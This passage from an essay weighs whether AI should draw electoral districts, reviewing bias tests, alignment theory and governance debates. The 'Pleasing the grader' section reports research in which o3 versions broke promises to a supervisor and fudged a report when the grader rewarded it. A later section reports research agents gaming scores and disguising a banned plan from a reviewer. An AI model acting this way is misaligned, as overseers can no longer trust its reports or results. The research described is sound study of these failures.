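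Their other political measure, "Partisan Bias", doesn't count seats at all. It doubles each district's Democratic vote share, subtracts 1 and averages the results. With equal turnout this is just the Democrats' lead in the statewide vote, which is the same for every map. The toy state, with Blue in place of the Democrats, shows what the two measures reward:

| | Row plan | Column plan | Mixed plan | Block plan |
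|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfairness" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| "Partisan Bias" | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Seats | Blue 5, Red 0 | Blue 3, Red 2 | Red 3, Blue 2 | Blue 3, Red 2 |

The column plan scores perfectly on the main measure because every district is unanimous. The bias measure gives the same score to a map where Blue wins every seat and a map where the minority wins most seats.

Some of the published figures also look wrong. Michigan's bias scores are negative, which should mean its average district leaned Republican, but Joe Biden won the state by almost three points. One test in Arizona has an Unfairness of 0.502, although the losing side in a two-party race can't have more than half the votes. The populations of the "enacted" districts differ from the ideal by an average of 3% to 10%, far more than the law allows in a new congressional map. These may therefore be old districts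 whose populations had changed over ten years.

### Swapping the models

Li and colleagues tried nine language models from American, European and Chinese developers, and the Unfairness scores barely changed. They ranged from 0.346 to 0.349 in Pennsylvania and from 0.394 to 0.406 in North Carolina. This result bears on the possible concern that a model with political leanings would negotiate better for one party.

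The number of candidate maps mattered far more than the choice of model. When the models had 10 maps to choose from at each step instead of 50, Pennsylvania's score rose from about 0.35 to 0.43, an increase more than 20 times the range between models. Increasing the number beyond 50 made almost no difference. Whoever sets up the negotiation has to pick this number, and neither party bargains over it.

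Li and colleagues also gave the two parties different models. Of six arrangements, pairing two fairly weak models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the Democrats and GPT-4o mini for the Republicans, produced the lowest Unfairness in four of the five states reported. Swapping the two models raised Unfairness in all five. Li and colleagues conclude that the protocol stays fair even when one side has a better model. But neither measure counts seats, so a stronger model could have won its party more seats without changing the scores much. The same problem weakens their finding that language models are better strategists than simple rules, such as always choosing the map with the greatest partisan gain, because the models had lower Unfairness but were instructed to help their party.

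The experiment shows that language models can carry out a bargaining procedure quickly, in under 30 seconds for most states, but it is weak evidence that the resulting maps are fair. It also doesn't test whether a language model can draw a map, because ReCom drew all the lines.

There seems to be little other published research in which language models draw, audit or explain electoral maps. More general experiments can show how AI systems behave when given a disputed goal or an imperfect score, but applying those results to redistricting requires some guesswork.

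### Political neutrality as a score

AI companies have had to define political neutrality in order to measure it in their chatbots. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One question about immigration condemns "racist border militarization", while another says the country is being invaded. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

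- dismissing the user's point of view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Lower scores are better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias.

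Anthropic, which makes Claude, instead asks a chatbot for help with opposing sides of an issue and compares the answers to check whether both sides get the same treatment. Anthropic's standard, quoted in Fortune (2025), is to engage with competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis." According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and also measures how often the chatbot acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses.

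Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The scores are from November 2025, and the leading companies have since released newer models.

The two tests can score the same behavior differently. A chatbot that writes an equally passionate and well-argued essay for whichever side asks could get a perfect even-handedness score, because each side gets the same quality of help, but it could do badly on OpenAI's test because it amplifies each user's slant. OpenAI's definition is closer to the neutrality of a reference book, and the other company's is closer to equal service for both sides. Both are reasonable, just as proportionality and competitiveness are both reasonable goals for a map.

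Even a written definition can be interpreted in different ways. The appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a test in which Anthropic replaced its Claude grader with GPT-5 for 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but said little more than that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs down. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest published score, so that score depends partly on which grader Anthropic used. Anthropic published this comparison along with its test, so others can repeat it.

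Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors had users judge the political slant of AI models' answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the instructions made many models' answers seem more neutral. This approach doesn't rely on a company's definition of neutrality or an AI grader, but the result depends on which users the researchers ask, and what counts as neutral changes with public opinion.

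A 2025 order by the Trump administration requires companies that sell chatbots to the U.S. government to keep them free of political bias. *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* points out that the order's definition of bias refers to the government's own position on contested issues, including diversity, equity and inclusion programs. The Office of Management and Budget had until November 20, 2025, to tell agencies how to apply the order's standards when buying models.

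A chatbot that gave the cases for and against DEI programs in equal depth would do well on Anthropic's test, but the same answers could count against it if the order treats the case for DEI programs as bias. A government is entitled to specify what it wants from the AI it buys, but calling that specification neutral hides a political choice. Alabama's race-blind benchmark raised the same problem, because both sides in the case claimed to be defending equal treatment.

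These tests measure what chatbots write about politics, so they are indirect evidence about map-drawing. A model could describe both parties' views on redistricting evenhandedly and still recommend a compactness rule that would lose one of them several seats.

### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and strengthening the behavior that scores well. The grader that assigns the scores is often an automated program. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

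Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

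grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

The gap would be negative for a model that cares only about users and positive for one that cares only about the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt wouldn't work as well, because models often suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a model that sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

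To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward pleasing the grader, perhaps because its training had been too weak.

The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The later versions sided more strongly with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

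Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The documents implied either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
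|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Those results alone would make it look quite trustworthy. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model depend more on its estimate of the grader's preferences. It doesn't show how often released models behave this way, because these versions had no safety training and the researchers chose tasks where they expected the behavior to be common.

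Redistricting has long had a simpler version of this problem, because conventional optimizers exploit loopholes such as the one that turnout differences create in the efficiency gap. The o3 results are a reason to doubt that a language model that expects its map to be graded by the efficiency gap would recognize the loophole and do what the legislature meant.

The broken promises may also be relevant to redistricting. Human mapmakers sometimes say that they ignored partisan data, as Trende did in Utah. An AI agent with access to election results could promise to do the same, and it might be impossible to tell from the finished map whether it had. A state could avoid the issue by leaving election results off the agent's computer, though a capable model may already have information about roughly where each party's voters live.

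### Work that a score can check

AI systems can now do some research better than experts when the results can be scored reliably. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes, saw its score on three to five tests, and tried again. The agents never saw the questions on these tests, and a further test was hidden from them completely.

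The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

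The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean across the tests. If one method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, while another closes 50% on all three, an ordinary average ranks the first method higher, at 60% to 50%. The geometric mean gives the first method zero, so the second ranks higher. Chen and colleagues wanted methods that improved scores on every test, and they also found that improvements from optimizing a single test did not carry over to others. This supports using several measures to judge maps, as long as people agree that every measure should improve.

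The agents sometimes tried to get a higher score without a better method. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, much like someone who reruns a redistricting program from new starting points until it produces a convenient map. Other cheating included disguising a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported as winners came from cheating, but they acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

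Many parts of redistricting suit this kind of agent because a computer can check populations, contiguity, county splits and shape scores in seconds. AI agents given a complete specification could probably write better search programs and find maps that score better than any that people or older software have produced. The specification would then matter more, because a stronger optimizer finds more plans that satisfy the specification's wording but not its purpose.

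### Work that needs judgment

Language models have done much worse at choosing which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

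With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often land five points above or below 50%, so small differences between models mean little. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models did little reasoning and no web searches. The low scores are therefore better evidence about quick judgments than about what models could do with more time. But they fit other results on open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

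*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI systems miss, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. People would then trust a system that doesn't deserve it. A redistricting agent could make a similar mistake by choosing a fairness measure that sounds reasonable but fails in the state it is redistricting, as partisan symmetry does in Utah.

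The comparison between research and redistricting fails in one respect, because Baig and colleagues needed correct answers for their test and so looked for cases where people agreed. They had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, kept only judgments made with strong confidence, and used only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Before the discussions, agreement was only 53%.

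A test of redistricting judgment built this way would have to leave out most of the political disputes. Experts would probably agree that a compact map with few split counties is better than a sprawling one that splits many for no reason. They would be less likely to agree on whether Utah should have adopted Map 1 or Map 2, since each did better on different measures. Even a model that matched experts perfectly on the easy pairs would have no correct answer to learn for the Utah maps.

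## Who should set the objective when an AI does the optimizing

Experts disagree about the right map for Utah, so an AI system can't learn it from them, and somebody has to give the system an objective. Much of the research on making AI systems do what people want, known as AI alignment, is about how this goes wrong. People may leave things they care about out of the objective, or they may want different things from one another. Redistricting has both problems, and fixing the first can make the second worse.

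### Goals that nobody wrote down

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function to a contract. Contracts rarely cover every situation, because people make mistakes and some terms are too costly to draft or too hard to enforce. They still work because courts and shared customs fill the gaps. A reward function has no such support unless somebody builds it. A judge applying a rule against splitting counties can consider its purpose, but a program that counts the number of split counties treats Utah's four-way division of Salt Lake County as a single split.

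In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze what an optimizer does when its score omits some of what a person values. In their model, the person values *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the score includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

Their first theorem is that if the program settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum. Otherwise the program could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that counts, and improve its score. This isn't always bad, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. Let *U*(*s*) be the person's utility in state *s*, and let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that the state is possible. Suppose that for every level *u*,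 the set

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then the program eventually drives utility below any level you care to name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the feed starts with plenty of variety and well-being:

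| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Program's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best possible score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Here, a weak optimizer that stops partway leaves people better off than a strong one that finishes, because improving the attributes listed in the objective worsens the omitted ones, and those can decline a lot. If there were no such tradeoff, or if a constraint stopped the decline early, a stronger optimizer could be harmless or useful.

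In redistricting, leaving a value out of the objective can do much or little harm to it. The program behind Wisconsin's Wright map had a limit on population differences but no objective to reduce them, and the differences came close to the limit, as the first theorem would suggest. But Schutzman's most compact plans for North Carolina were also almost perfectly symmetric, so leaving symmetry out of the objective there would have done little harm. It would have done more in Pennsylvania, so someone has to measure the loss in each state. The loss is limited because a state has a finite number of possible maps, but it can still be large enough that a party loses every seat.

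One remedy is to make the program hold every omitted attribute at its current value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitable score is then a real gain. In the feed example this blocks all progress, because the starting point already uses up the whole budget. Wisconsin's "least change" rule was a similar idea, and it protected the old gerrymander because limiting change also preserves the flaws of the starting point.

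The other remedy is to keep revising the score. Define the sensitivity of attribute *i* as

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much utility people gain per unit of resources spent on it. In the feed, it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so at the start it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement but 1/14 for the other two attributes. Scoring the most sensitive attributes is therefore right at first. Partway through, all four sensitivities are 1/10, and people should switch the program off. This procedure guarantees improvement if the program wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. If the program might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is never to turn it on.

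Combining the two remedies works even better. If the program first trades revenue against variety with everything else frozen, utility rises from 16 to 18. If it then trades engagement against well-being, utility reaches its maximum of 20. More capable systems make this harder because they leave less time between checks.

I would not carry this advice over to redistricting unchanged.

 

Vickrey, and later Weaver and Hess, wanted people to commit to a rule before seeing its results. A legislature that changes the objective each time it dislikes the seat count would say it is correcting a mistake, but its opponents would call it gerrymandering. The model can't be used to distinguish the two because it includes only one person, with one utility function, so nobody in it can gain at someone else's expense.

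### Whose preferences the AI would learn

Developers often have a system infer an objective from people's choices instead of writing one themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they have people judge a language model's answers, train a scoring function to predict those judgments, and then train the model to give answers that score well.

A system that learns its objective from people's preferences can confuse what they want with what they think will get it for them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, even slight confusion of this kind can cause severe misalignment. In redistricting, compactness is a likely source of this confusion. Many people like compact districts because they take odd shapes as a sign of cheating. A system that learned only that people like compact districts would pursue compactness even where, as in Florida,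 compact maps favor one party.

Suppose, though, that the AI correctly infers how all 25 voters in the toy state rank three of its maps. The ten Red voters want Red seats. Eight Blue voters want Blue seats, and the other seven care most about compactness, measured by cut edges.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Red | Mixed plan (Red 3, Blue 2) | Block plan (Blue 3, Red 2) | Row plan (Blue 5, Red 0) |
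| 8 Blue, for seats | Row plan | Block plan | Mixed plan |
| 7 Blue, for compactness | Block plan | Mixed plan | Row plan |

Even when the AI knows everyone's preferences, the plan it returns depends on whose preferences it counts and how it combines them. If it picks the plan with the most first choices, it returns the mixed plan and Red gets a majority of seats. If it compares the plans two at a time, the block plan beats the mixed plan by 15 to 10 and the row plan by 17 to 8, so Blue gets the majority. If the developers consult only the Blue voters, the row plan wins under either method and Red gets no seats.

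In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly address which people to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine the answers. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, have worked on such questions for decades. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the research that followed, including proofs that some alignment methods violate basic conditions for combining preferences fairly. The theory is useful for identifying bad rules, but it doesn't single out one good rule or determine who belongs in the electorate.

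Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that an AI could follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these differ. For example, the instructions in Utah's Proposition 4 mentioned partisan symmetry, and its evident intention was to stop maps that unduly favor a party. But in Utah, applying partisan symmetry literally can produce such maps.

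Gabriel thinks theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their disagreements, and that they don't need to find the true moral principles. He considers asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, which is close to Vickrey's second condition. Redistricting is a hard test for this approach because the people who choose the principles usually know which party they belong to and can simulate how each principle would affect that party.

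### What voters say they would accept

People's choice of map can depend heavily on what the question mentions. *Party Over Principles* reports an experiment in which people could choose a new map from a nonpartisan nonprofit, and the map was presented as more democratic. In the control group, 51% chose it. The share fell to 21% when the question mentioned respondents' own representation, to 22% when it mentioned their party's power, and to 18% when it mentioned both.

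McCarthy (2019) is more optimistic, arguing from two experiments that most citizens prefer a fair map to a gerrymander that helps their side, though a committed minority doesn't. Party labels still made partisans in the experiments more likely, on average, to choose the gerrymander. The two results may be compatible, because McCarthy's respondents chose between a fair map and an unfair one, whereas in most real disputes each side says its own map is the fair one.

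People also care who draws the districts. USC Bedrosian Center's *Americans Don't Trust Their Congressional Maps to be Drawn Fairly* describes a survey in which 73% of California voters thought the process was fair after learning that independent commissions draw the lines, compared with 32% of those told, incorrectly, that the legislature does. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Mahoning Matters' *Who should draw congressional districts?*, 52% of Americans wanted an independent commission to handle redistricting and 17% wanted the state legislature to.

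AI doesn't start with that kind of trust. YouGov (2026) found that 32% of Americans trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56% trust it not much or not at all. None of these surveys included a question about an AI-drawn map. The closest evidence comes from Guest and colleagues' website, where most visitors preferred the computed map without knowing who would win under it. From these numbers, I would guess that a commission using AI has a better chance of acceptance than an AI alone, but that hasn't been tested.

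### The case for delegating

Supporters of delegation can argue that people do the job badly. Human mapmakers hide their motives, and a court may spend years trying to work them out, whereas a written objective can be inspected. Guest and colleagues hope that arguing about objectives would improve democratic debate, because people would have to discuss principles instead of individual lines. Even with a rule to minimize travel time, they would have to decide whether to measure it on foot, by car or by public transport.

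Strong optimizers also find maps that people miss, so some trade-offs that politicians describe as unavoidable may disappear after a better search, as Swamy and colleagues found in Wisconsin. If the search finds a map that is both fairer and compact, an official who says that fairer districts would require ugly shapes has to respond to that map.

These are good arguments for using computers, but they support letting a computer search for maps much more than letting it set the objective. Cho, who testified for Pennsylvania's legislature, and the political scientist Bruce Cain want automation that keeps people at the center. They think the most important choices in a map are political and philosophical, so the effort should go into designing the process that governs the technology. Duchin and Spencer remark that computers only do what people tell them to do. This also bears on neutrality, because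 a program that ignores race does so on somebody's instructions.

The remark applies better to a conventional program than to a language model, which weakens the argument from inspection. Anyone can read a prompt asking for "fair and compact districts", but they can't tell from it which measure of fairness the model will use. And if training has taught the model to produce whatever its grader scores highly, as in the o3 experiments, its explanation of the map may be whatever reviewers are likely to approve.

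Zhang proposes a middle course in which independent commissions draw the maps with help from algorithms. In Arizona, California, Colorado and Michigan, ordinary citizens draw the lines, and opponents search their pasts for party connections. Nobody can prove that a commissioner has no political leanings, but the public could judge the commission's work by comparing the finished map with simulated ones. Commissioners could also use algorithms to learn how redistricting works, find better maps, and identify trade-offs early enough to ask the public about them.

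Zhang also suggests that an algorithm could supply a default or backup plan. If the algorithm's map becomes law when a commission deadlocks, the side that likes that map has no reason to compromise, so whoever specified the default has already influenced the negotiation.

### Safeguards and the power of the menu

Publishing the specification is the minimum. It didn't prevent a biased rule in Utah, but it let the plaintiffs' expert show what the rule would do. For a language model, the published record would need to include the model version and every choice the model made. It would be safer for the model to turn its instructions into an explicit formula, for people to approve that formula, and for an ordinary program to do the search.

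Sensitivity tests repeat the search with other reasonable settings. If the same party wins the same seats each time, there is no need to keep arguing about the settings. AI agents could make thousands of these runs practical, but each party could also learn from the results which settings to demand. Testing a proposed rule on other states first might catch a general flaw like the Utah paradox without revealing which party would gain in the state considering the rule, though it would miss problems specific to that state's geography.

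Letting rivals submit their own plans is a good check on how well the official program searches. In 2013, plans from Mexico's parties beat the program's score in most states. But everyone in such a contest works toward the same objective, so the contest can't fix a bad objective. It would also be less fair if one party had a much stronger AI, whereas Mexico gave all its parties the same software.

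A menu of Pareto-efficient plans leaves the objective partly open, because people can see how much of one goal they must give up for another before they choose. The standard objection is that whoever writes the menu keeps the power. In the toy state, leaving one plan off the menu is enough to change the result. With all three plans on the menu, the block plan wins every head-to-head vote. If the AI or its operator omits it, the mixed plan beats the row plan by 17 to 8 and Red gets its majority. Nothing looks wrong, because both remaining plans are Pareto-efficient and the vote is honest.

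Publishing the whole frontier and letting anyone add a plan would answer most of this objection, but not all of it, because the choice of criteria determines which plans are on the frontier. A real frontier may also contain thousands of plans, and somebody has to shorten the list before a commission can discuss it. If an AI does that by picking "representative" examples, it is again choosing which plans the commission sees.

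A legislature that makes the final choice of map is accountable to voters, but through elections held under that map. In Iowa, a nonpartisan agency draws the map and lawmakers vote on it. *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* finds signs that partisan bias lay behind the rejection of the agency's first proposal in 2021. The map that lawmakers then enacted was not an outlier, but it did worse on vote share than the simulated maps. Lawmakers' power to reject a map was enough to bring politics back into the process. After *Callais*, a legislature's partisan goals can also become part of the standard for judging its map.

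A citizen commission has less to gain from the lines than legislators do, though voters can't remove its members at the next election. It would probably be better to have a commission set the criteria before anyone runs the program, consider plans from outside, and give written reasons for its choice that a court can review. The commission would still be making political decisions, but it would take public responsibility for them.

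### Is drawing districts a task or an act of government?

AI company leaders debated a broader version of this question in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Its supporters argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, and they point to self-driving cars. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also argued for keeping people in control.

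Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has criticized what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to Ball, people share this view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

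Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said the reporting blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called AI governing society "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He thought automating whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, could save many lives, but that some of this automation may need to slow down or stop, particularly where AI builds the next AI systems.

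Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Mills lists several, including a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions where lives are at stake. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. Axios stood by its original report.

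As summarized in 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, governing covers political power and the rules by which society runs, and humans must have the final say over it. Districts allocate political power, so choosing a map is governing by this definition. Once people have decided to minimize split counties, searching for the plan that does so looks more like writing software.

Setting the objective and optimizing for it are hard to separate in practice. Amodei's example tasks have fairly clear measures of success, such as fewer crashes or more surviving patients, but a map has none that both parties accept. A workable test is whether another competent system with the same instructions could have returned a map under which different people win. If so, the instructions left a political decision open and the AI made it. Redistricting programs often fail this test, since different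 starting maps or sampler settings can change the number of seats each party is expected to win. People would then have to tighten the instructions or choose among the results themselves.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be strict about who sets the objective. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power, through many separate decisions to rely on machines that do a job better. They expect this to weaken voting, among other controls. Redistricting is a small job compared with running an economy, but a mistake in it is unusually hard to reverse, because the legislators who could take the job back from the AI would owe their seats to its map.
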